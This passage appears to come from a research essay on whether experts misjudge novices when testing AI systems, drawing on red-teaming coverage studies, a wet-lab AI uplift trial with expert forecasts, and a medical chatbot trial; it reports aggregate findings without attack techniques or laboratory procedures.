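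Anchoring does not seem to be the whole explanation, because relying less on their own knowledge did not help people rank questions by difficulty in an experiment by Tullis and Feder. The 352 students each studied the answers to some trivia questions once, others two or three times, and others not at all. One group answered each question before estimating how many other students would know it, while the other group made all of its estimates first. Those who estimated first relied less on their own ability to answer, but their estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with true difficulty, against 0.48 in the group that answered first. In both groups, students overestimated how many others would know an answer by more when they had studied it more, though this increase was somewhat smaller among those who estimated first.

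Tullis and Feder conclude that the students ranked less accurately mainly because they had little good information about other people, so setting aside their own experience left them with nothing better to use. Tullis and Feder do not claim to explain the overestimates, which anchoring could still account for. Their conclusion would explain why the remedies failed, since an instruction to think like a beginner supplies no facts about beginners. Nathan's workshop for algebra teachers did supply such facts, which may be why the teachers' rankings changed.

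Nathan and colleagues suggest that experts may overlook methods that beginners use because expertise can act as a mental set, a habit of approaching a problem in one way that makes other ways harder to see. They cite a study by Wiley (1998), who gave word puzzles to people who knew a lot about baseball. Puzzles of this kind ask for one word that goes with three others, such as "plate", "broken" and "shot". A baseball fan thinks of "home plate", and "broken home" also fits, but the answer is "glass". Wiley found that on puzzles with a misleading baseball answer, the experts did worse than people who knew little about the game. An algebra teacher who sees an equation in every story problem may overlook other methods for the same reason.

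### What specialists miss when they test software

The closest precedent for AI testing is software design, where designers have long had to choose between asking specialists to examine a product and watching ordinary people use it. In an inspection, specialists check the screens for features that will confuse people, often against a list of design principles. In a user test, people like the intended customers attempt set tasks while an observer notes where they get stuck.

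Comparisons of expert inspection and user testing have given conflicting results. In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, Jeffries and colleagues (1991) had separate groups evaluate the same product before its release, each using a different method. The specialists who inspected it found more serious problems than the user test or any other method, with the least effort, but they also reported many trivial ones. Karat, Campbell and Fiegel (1992) compared user tests on two office programs with structured walkthroughs, in which reviewers work through typical tasks themselves. The user tests found the most problems, including some fairly severe ones that the reviewers missed.

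*Damaged Merchandise?* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) later examined five influential comparisons, including these two, and found weaknesses in the design of all five. The studies are therefore too weak to give a reliable figure for the share of problems that specialists miss. They are still evidence against the claims that inspection finds nearly everything and that specialists can't tell what users will struggle with.

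Specialists also predict problems that no user in the test then has. Researchers usually count these as false alarms, which can be unfair because a small test can miss real problems. If a fault affects one user in 20, a test with six people has about a 74% chance of missing it. Such a fault could still matter a great deal in a product with a million users, especially if it does serious harm. A test needs many more than six users before finding no problem is good evidence that the problem is rare.

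Evaluators also disagree with each other. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies in which several people had evaluated the same system by the same method. The average overlap between the problems found by any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Both new and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Some of the studies involved watching users who described their thoughts aloud, but this still required judgement, because two people can watch the same user hesitate and disagree about whether anything is wrong. A second or third evaluator should therefore find problems that the first one missed, unless they all miss the same ones.

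The type of expertise seems to matter more than the amount. Nielsen (1992) asked three groups to inspect a telephone system that callers operated by pressing keys. On average, people without usability training found 22% of the known problems, usability specialists found 41%, and specialists who also had experience with that kind of system found 60%. More expertise clearly helped, but usability specialists study how people go wrong with machines, and many have spent years watching it happen. They have more in common with the English teachers who had trained as teachers than with those who knew only literature. Nielsen's result gives no reason to think the engineer who built the telephone system would have done as well.

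### Opposite mistakes

Experts can overestimate a beginner because of the curse of knowledge, or underestimate the same beginner because of the expert blind spot. For example, a chef with the curse of knowledge might give a friend a white sauce recipe that begins with a roux and expect it to go well, but the friend burns the flour. A chef with a blind spot might know that the friend can't make a roux and wrongly conclude that the friend can't make the sauce. The friend could still make it in five minutes by shaking cornflour and cold milk in a jar, then heating the mixture until it thickens.

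An expert could make both mistakes, overestimating how many beginners will manage the standard method and never thinking of the simpler one. The two errors could cancel out, so that the expert predicts the right number of successes but is wrong about how beginners will achieve them. Someone would have to watch what the beginners did to discover this, because comparing the expert's forecast with their average result would not reveal it.

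## What the hypothesis predicts for AI testing, and what would count as evidence

The claim that experts don't understand beginners is too vague to test, because almost any surprising trial result would seem to confirm it. An expert who tests an AI system can be wrong about novices in at least four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four ways to be wrong about novices

Suppose a company builds a chatbot to help people repair bicycles and hires a professional mechanic to test it. She predicts that 80 in 100 beginners could mend a puncture with its help, but only 50 can. This is an error of level, and so would be a prediction that was too low, such as 20.

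She also gets the order of difficulty wrong. She expects beginners to have more trouble adjusting the gears than changing an inner tube, since gears take more understanding. But most of them get the gears right by turning the adjuster one click at a time until the noise stops, while many pinch the new tube as they lever the tyre back on.

Evaluators make an error of coverage when they never try the inputs or routes that novices use. The mechanic types "chain skips under load on the smallest sprocket" and gets a good answer. Beginners type "bike jumps when I push hard", and the chatbot wrongly tells them to raise the saddle. The mechanic never discovers this failure because it would not occur to her to describe the fault that way.

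An evaluator makes a grading error when they judge an output by what an expert would make of it, but a novice would read or use it differently. The mechanic gives full marks to instructions for removing the left pedal that describe it only as "reverse-threaded". A beginner who doesn't know that this means turning the spanner clockwise will turn it anticlockwise, as usual, and tighten the pedal.

The curse of knowledge mainly predicts errors of level, with experts expecting too much. The expert blind spot predicts errors of order, which could lead to errors of coverage if experts skip routes they think are hopeless. But the algebra studies didn't test coverage directly, because Nathan and colleagues gave teachers a set of problems to rank instead of asking them to come up with their own. Red-teamers have to come up with their own questions, and a person who ranks other people's questions badly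 might still think of a wide range of them, or the reverse.

### Measuring what a team misses

Coverage can be defined as the share of novice-reachable failures that a team finds:

coverage = novice-reachable failures the team found ÷ all novice-reachable failures

A failure is novice-reachable if someone with little training in the field could plausibly cause it. If the bicycle chatbot has 40 novice-reachable failures and a team of mechanics finds 12 of them, the team's coverage is 30%. The mechanics may also find 50 failures that only another mechanic would trigger. The company should fix those too, but they don't count toward coverage.

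Nobody has a complete list of the failures novices can reach, so researchers have to build one by watching novices use the system. Researchers can still use an incomplete list to compare two teams fairly, as long as neither team supplied it. If the novice team supplied the list, it would automatically score 100%.

Expert testers have a blind spot in this sense if they find fewer of these failures than novice testers do for the same effort, and if they tend to miss the same ones as each other.

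To equalise effort, a fair comparison of experts and novices would match the number of people and the hours they spend, with everyone starting afresh, rather than the number of messages. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. The comparison would also match people on skill with AI systems. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who had used its Claude models for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations, which their choice of tasks did not explain. That may partly reflect the kind of person who adopts AI early. But if the experts in a comparison use chatbots every day and the novices never have, nobody can tell whether knowledge of the field made the difference.

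A team can also miss a failure by chance, as happens in small user tests of software. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts has about a 59% chance of missing a harmful reply that the model gives to one prompt in 1,000.

### Why the misses have to be shared

Suppose beginners can run into 100 failures and each of three experts misses 70 of them (these figures are invented). If the experts' misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given failure is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so together they would miss about 34 failures. A team of ten would miss about 3.

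Now suppose that 65 of the 100 failures appear only in response to wording that no expert would use. Each expert still misses 70, as before, but the three together miss 65, and so would a team of ten. Hiring more experts would not uncover those 65 failures, but adding one person who writes differently might.

People who work separately make the same mistakes, even without a difference in expertise. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it, then ran every version on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if mistakes were independent and occurred at the measured failure rates. One explanation they offer is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different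 people make mistakes on the same parts.

Failures that all the experts miss are weak evidence of a blind spot unless novices find them. If novices miss them too, the failures are probably hard to find. If the experts find fewer failures than novices do, but each expert misses different ones, a bigger team may be enough to fix the problem.

Forecasts have a similar problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources whose errors are related are worth only a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors have the same correlation, ρ:

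equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts provide less information than two independent ones, and adding more experts never provides more than those two would. If experts share a mistaken picture of what beginners can do, averaging fifty forecasts may be hardly more accurate than averaging five.

### Left out, or impossible to see

A red team can miss a route a novice would take because its instructions didn't cover that route or because its members couldn't think of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both a red team's composition and its instructions can influence which risks it covers. We therefore can't identify blind spots from a list of misses alone, because only a failure to think of the route counts as one.

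Testers' instructions can explain much of what they miss. As CSET explains, the threat model determines which tests are "fair game" and what counts as a harmful output. Testers who are looking for ways to steal a company's emails have no reason to check whether the same assistant gives bad advice about a parking fine. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that people or programs searching a fixed list of harms will not find a harm that is missing from the list, however hard they search. In a small test, Gaikwad put 75 requests to an openly available model in English and got no unsafe replies. The same requests in five other languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, produced 35 unsafe replies out of 375. Machine translation and automated grading make the exact rate doubtful. Even if the pattern is right, it doesn't show that the people who wrote the English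 benchmark were unable to see the problem, since they presumably knew that people speak other languages.

There is good reason to think that testers often overlook ordinary users. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners described building test data without any particular group of users in mind. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues compared three red-teaming datasets with real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. Requests for advice and recommendations made up about 30% of the flagged conversations but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming dataset. The red-teamers were mostly not subject specialists, so expertise is unlikely to explain the difference. Their instructions explain only part of it. Weidinger and colleagues directed their own red-teamers towards hate speech and stereotypes, but the other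 two exercises gave more open-ended instructions. Those red-teamers still concentrated on things like help with crime and leaked personal data, which the organisers had not singled out as main targets. Open-ended instructions are evidently not enough to get people to test ordinary requests.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the instructions. They could ask one group of experts to find faults in general and another to find the faults that beginners would run into, and give two groups of novices the same instructions. If the experts asked about beginners cover those faults as well as the novices do, the original instructions were the problem, and better ones are an easy fix. If they keep missing the same failures, they have a blind spot, and the company needs to bring in novices or records of what novices do.

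Even with hindsight, the two explanations can be hard to tell apart. Gaikwad recounts how cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics behind secure systems, until a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty installation and from criminals exploiting the banks' own procedures. Gaikwad attributes the oversight to their mathematical training, but they might also have regarded branch procedures as somebody else's job.

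### What a gap in scores can and can't show

A large gap between a model's standalone score and its users' assisted score may reflect a blind spot among expert evaluators, but it does not prove one. For example, if the model answers 90% of the questions correctly by itself and people using it answer 60% correctly, the specialists who wrote the test may have overlooked something about people.

Part of the gap, however, may come from the format of the tests given to the chatbot alone. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had online workers answer multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and compared their results with the chatbot's own. The chatbot's score differed from the users' by an average of 21 percentage points when it had to reply with a single letter, as in many benchmarks, and by 10 points when it could answer in its own words. The users' scores were the same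 in both comparisons, so about half of the original difference came from the single-letter format.

Users can also make the result worse or better. Chang and colleagues found that users worded questions more ambiguously than the benchmark did, but sometimes noticed the model's mistakes. This helps explain why, on mathematics, users of the stronger of the two models did worse than the model alone, while users of the weaker one did not.

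A blind spot concerns what experts believe or can think of, which neither score measures. A specialist might know that users will do much worse than the model and still test the model alone because a trial would take four months. To show an error of level, researchers would have to ask specialists to predict the assisted score before anyone measured it. To show an error of order, they would have to ask them to predict which questions users will find hardest.

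### How AI testing differs from teaching algebra

People who test AI systems work under different conditions from teachers ranking a list of problems, and some of these conditions should make any blind spot smaller.

Testers may have instructions to imitate novices. Weidinger and colleagues told their red-teamers what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information, and how hard to push the model. Instructions like these should reduce coverage errors that come from never considering ordinary users. They may help less when a tester tries to write like a beginner and can't. In the experiments on the curse of knowledge, asking people to take a beginner's point of view did not improve their predictions, so a tester probably needs examples of what beginners type.

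Testers also get an answer from the model within seconds. A mechanic who thinks a vague question will produce a useless reply can try one and discover that she was wrong, which the teachers couldn't do while they ranked problems. This should help a great deal with beliefs about the model but much less with beliefs about people, since she can't learn from the reply whether a beginner would have asked the question or understood the answer.

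Testers are paid to find faults, so they have more reason than a teacher at a summer workshop to look in unlikely places. But Weidinger and colleagues warn that red-teamers tend to drift towards faults that are familiar or easy to exploit, and that rewarding quick finds can make this worse. A specialist paid for each fault might reasonably stay with the kinds of question she knows best.

The model may narrow the difference between experts and novices. A student confused by an algebra problem is stuck with its wording, but a chatbot can often work out what a clumsy request means and give a beginner's vague question the same answer as a mechanic's precise one. Experts who test only precise questions would then miss fewer failures. But they might also underestimate novices more, if they assume that someone who can't name a part can't get help with it.

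There is some evidence that this translation is incomplete. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports a correlation above 0.92 between the years of education needed to understand people's prompts and those needed to understand Claude's replies. A reply in simpler language isn't necessarily worse, and may well be better for a beginner, though The Decoder presents the correlation as better prompts getting better answers. The figure also includes comparisons between countries, which are weak evidence of what happens when two people in the same country ask the same thing in different words. Still, it suggests that experts and novices see different replies, which would make grading errors more likely.

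Developers also have records of real use on a scale that no teacher has. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replacing the old model's last reply in recent conversations with one written by a new model. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. Users wrote the prompts, so nobody had to guess how a beginner would phrase a question. This should greatly reduce errors of coverage for common failures.

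Simulating deployment with real conversations won't remove every blind spot. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which could easily include a malicious novice's attempts to do something terrible. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), explains that with representative conversations, coverage depends partly on simulating enough of them and partly on recognising misbehaviour when it appears. If an expert's idea of a good answer guides the grading, grading errors will remain. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, so it would have missed a beginner who sends a photograph of a broken bicycle and asks what is wrong. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see records of real conversations because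 they are private.

Outside specialists are therefore the testers most likely to have a blind spot, particularly if they rarely meet beginners. The type of task should matter too. Algebra teachers erred where the subject had a standard method but students had another that worked. If the finding carries over to AI testing, specialists should be least reliable on tasks that a novice can complete with a model's help without following the expert's method, and more reliable on tasks that can be done only one way.

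## How well experts predicted what novices could do with AI in a laboratory

In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, had beginners work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Before the results were known, other researchers directly tested whether experts misjudge how well novices perform by asking virologists, biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters to predict how the beginners would do. Most overestimated the beginners' performance, and the virologists gave the highest predictions.

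### Eight weeks without a teacher

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, where the norm is 100. Beginners in general would probably have done worse.

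All 153 participants had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and AI. The AI group could use the leading models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offered in the summer of 2025, without the filters that normally block content about dangerous biology. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines for the internet-only group, and only four of its 76 members later reported using AI for the study.

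The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, because someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three skills. Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions and nobody to ask. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

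### What the novices managed

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

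The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, the AI group had small leads in measuring liquids (82% against 78%), producing the virus (18% against 12%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%), but did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%).

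Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for how much people differ in ability and tasks differ in difficulty. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners could do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 could do it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52.

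The researchers also divided every task except the liquid-measuring exercise into steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that takes an early lead will tend to keep it. Still, the results as a whole suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help, and that a very large effect is unlikely.

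### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 people for the Forecasting Research Institute: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what percentage of the beginners would complete all three core tasks with the internet alone, and what percentage would with AI. The table shows the median forecasts and the differences and ratios between them.

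| | Internet alone | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.33 |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

A forecast can differ from the result without being wrong, because another 153 people would have produced slightly different figures. In the internet group, five of 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%. The superforecasters' 8% and the whole panel's 12% fall within that range, but the virologists' 30% is far above it. In the AI group, four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. Every median forecast in the table for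 this group was above that range, though the superforecasters' 16% was close.

A forecast that 30% of beginners will complete all three tasks implies that at least 30% will complete the hardest one. Only 12% of the internet group produced the virus. The virologists must therefore have overestimated how many beginners would succeed at one or more of the individual tasks, not just how many would succeed at all three.

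### Too much faith in beginners, or in the AI

The virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 34.8 percentage points too high. Of that error, 23.4 points came from overrating beginners, because their forecast for beginners without AI was too high by that amount. The other 11.4 points came from overrating how much AI would help. They expected AI to add 10 points, but the AI group did 1.4 points worse than the group without it.

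Unlike the virologists, who mostly misjudged the beginners, the superforecasters mostly overestimated how much AI would help. Their median forecast for the AI group was 10.8 points too high, a smaller error than the virologists'. Only 1.4 points of that came from overrating how well beginners would do without AI, and the other 9.4 came from expecting AI to help more than it did.

Novices can also overrate AI's help. Hong and colleagues asked participants about it in the second and eighth weeks. Over that time, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

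The virologists were furthest off about how many beginners would succeed, but their forecasts were closest to the best estimate of AI's effect when that effect is expressed as a ratio. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. For the three core tasks, the pooled analysis gives a multiplier of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

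This is weak evidence that the virologists predicted better. The interval also includes 2, so the trial can't show that their ratio was more accurate than the superforecasters'. A high starting point also limits the ratio, because someone who expects 30% of beginners to succeed without AI can predict at most a 3.3-fold improvement, even if they expect every beginner to succeed with it. In percentage points, the two groups expected almost the same gain.

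Calculating how much help a typical virologist expected from AI also requires each virologist's pair of forecasts, because the ratio of the median forecasts can differ from the median of the individual ratios. Suppose one virologist predicts that success will rise from 10% to 30% with AI, another predicts a rise from 30% to 60%, and a third predicts 40% either way. The median forecasts are 30% without AI and 40% with it, which gives a ratio of 1.33. But the individual ratios are 3, 2 and 1, so their median is 2.

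### Knowledge of virology or skill at forecasting

Virologists, who know the most about this kind of work, expected the most from novices. The curse of knowledge would explain this, but the difference between the groups may be partly or wholly due to chance. None of the following comparisons by Parry and colleagues met the usual standard of p < 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.179 for the forecasts without AI and 0.065 for those with it, and comparing superforecasters with all the experts together gave 0.727 and 0.239.

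The researchers compared the groups using t-tests, which could easily miss a real difference with only 17 virologists. Because t-tests compare averages, a few extreme forecasts could also hide a difference in what most people in each group expected.

Parry and colleagues also checked the medians by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the people who answered. In more than 75% of these samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The researchers describe this ordering as robust, which seems too strong if it may not hold in almost a quarter of the samples.

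Their ranking of individual forecasters looks worse for the virologists. They scored everyone on 12 questions that by then had known answers, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, about three of the 15 should have been virologists, and the chance of having none would be roughly 1.5%. This figure probably overstates the evidence, because the cut-off was arbitrary and the researchers had tried others.

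Even if the difference is real, knowledge of virology may not have caused it. Parry and colleagues suggest that skill at forecasting may be more useful for predicting a trial than knowledge of the subject, though they caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. The institute had invited the superforecasters for their skill at forecasting, which was not why it chose the virologists. Overestimating a treatment's effect is also a common mistake, and Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters make it, on average, in social science experiments too.

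The biosecurity experts provide a partial check, since they weren't chosen for their forecasting skill either, and they still expected less of beginners than the virologists did. But the two groups may differ in more than their knowledge of laboratory work. Biosecurity experts may spend more time thinking about how attacks fail, for example, and some may have had just as much laboratory training. A better test would include people with no particular skill at forecasting and no knowledge of biology. If they also predicted 30% and 40%, knowledge of virology would not explain why the virologists' predictions were higher.

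Virologists may also have had the wrong beginners in mind. The novices they know are mostly students in laboratories, where a supervisor shows them what to do and colleagues can answer questions. A forecast of 30% might be sensible for those students, but the participants in the trial had no such help. This would still be an error of level, though describing the trial's conditions more vividly might correct it.

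Before the trial, there was little evidence to correct anyone's view. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, trial co-author Luca Righetti writes that a major point of disagreement had been how well novices would do without AI.

### Which tasks the beginners found hard

The forecasters predicted totals, so their answers are little help in checking whether experts ranked the tasks in the wrong order. The success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed for each core task before the trial are more useful. They used these rates in simulations to decide how many people to recruit.

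| | Assumed, internet alone | Actual, internet alone | Assumed, with AI | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The researchers assumed that people with AI would find growing cells the hardest of the three tasks, but it was by far the easiest. They also got the order of AI's benefits backwards. They assumed that AI would help most with assembling DNA (27 points), then with producing the virus (21) and growing cells (5). In fact, the AI group outperformed the internet group by nearly 14 points in growing cells and about 6 in producing the virus, but did slightly worse in assembling DNA.

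Experts could plausibly expect the opposite, that a beginner with a chatbot would do well at the planning and badly at the manual work, because the two require different kinds of knowledge. Keeping cells alive depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to work cleanly and recognise unhealthy cells, which people usually acquire by watching and practising under a mentor. Much of the work in assembling DNA is planning on a computer, where a language model ought to be useful.

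But beginners could also learn the manual work from videos. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach this kind of skill better than text does. As with the algebra students who solved story problems by unwinding them, experts expected beginners to struggle because they lacked something the usual method requires, but many succeeded with a different method. The trial doesn't show that videos were why they succeeded, though. People who searched YouTube more were only slightly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and that difference could have been chance.

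The comparison has other weaknesses. The assumed rates were inputs for a calculation, so they may not have been anyone's best guess. Participants also had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so fewer had a chance to finish. This requirement can't explain the results for assembling DNA, which was available early in the study and didn't depend on growing cells.

Hong and colleagues say that the work was considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested, and that many more people succeeded at growing cells without AI than they had anticipated. But their own assumption of 53% was almost exactly right, so they may be referring to what biologists generally expect. If so, biologists in general, and not only the trial's designers, misjudged which tasks novices would find harder, but nobody asked them to rank the tasks in advance.

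### Underrating the models

Experts have also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey, published in 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey asked when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

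Most of these experts were qualified to judge. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters, despite their skill at forecasting, also wrongly expected models to take until about 2030 to reach this kind of ability.

Experts therefore seem to have overrated novices and underrated models, but these mistakes concern different kinds of score. In the 2025 survey, experts predicted how well models would score on their own. In the later one, they predicted how well novices would score with a model's help, which also depends on whether a novice can ask a useful question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

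Forecasters may have overrated novices who used the models because they had earlier underrated the models themselves. By the time of the later survey, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A forecaster surprised by that result could reasonably have come to expect much more of AI, and then assumed that beginners would get most of the benefit. This fits Righetti's view that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone. But nobody has shown that the forecasters reasoned this way, and that reasoning wouldn't explain why virologists expected so many beginners to succeed without any AI.

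The forecasters may also have overestimated how helpful the models would be in practice. A model can do well on specialists' questions and still give a beginner poor advice, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models in the trial often gave poor advice. Righetti points out that a trial like this measures the model and the users' skill with it together, so a disappointing result alone can't show which was at fault. People who learned to use the models better might have gained more, but participants who used them more heavily were not reliably better at growing cells.

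An expert who overrates malicious novices will call for safeguards earlier than necessary, which costs money and inconveniences legitimate users, while one who underrates models may leave safeguards until too late. An expert who makes both mistakes could still be about as concerned as they should be, but only by luck, and the mistakes might no longer cancel out with a new model or better-trained novices.

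It is also unclear how much a test score should worry anyone. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the earlier survey, in which the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Models had done so by the time of the later survey, but the median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%.

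This suggests that experts may treat a high test score as a sign of great danger while it is hypothetical, then give it less weight once it is reached and no disaster follows. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the questions and the panels were not identical.

### Forecasts since the trial

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered another one, having learned the trial's results. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters evidently thought the risk depends partly on what novices can do in a laboratory, but also on much else.

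They also predicted what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the only result in that range is five successes.

The forecasters agree closely on something so uncertain, but this is weak evidence that they are right. They had all seen the same result and each other's predictions, so their errors are probably related. Under Clemen and Winkler's formula, 65 such forecasts may be worth little more than a few independent ones. The forecasters may have moved from expecting too much of AI to expecting too little. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, and wonder whether a repeat of the trial would surprise people in the same way.

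Active Site has committed to repeating the study, but Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about future trials in November 2026. They think those trials could show greater uplift because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

Specialists also still disagree about what novices can do. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) wrote *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* for SecureBio with colleagues who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on beginners' inexperience as a safeguard, because basic laboratory skills take weeks to learn and only expert judgement takes years. They point to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

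The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive in eight weeks. But far fewer managed the other core tasks, which is some reason for caution. People with decades of experience should be the most prone to the curse of knowledge, and students who enter competitions usually have teachers.

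## What happens when ordinary people ask the medical questions

Researchers often test medical chatbots on licensing-exam questions or on case descriptions that doctors have prepared. Patients write differently, and may leave out a symptom because it seems unimportant to them. If the tests never include messages like theirs, a model can score well while its users get poor advice.

Many of those users have not yet spoken to a professional. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing the advice models give patients, 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

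### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how well three models performed alone and how well people performed with their help. In autumn 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants had to choose what kind of care they needed and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Most did this for two scenarios.

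Three doctors developed the ten scenarios, which covered common conditions with symptoms they could describe without technical terms. The conditions included a cold, gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right choice from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have. Naming any condition on their combined list counted as a correct answer.

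The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group, who used their normal methods, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also put the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

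| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would have.

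The chatbots made no significant difference to the choice of care. Across the trial, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

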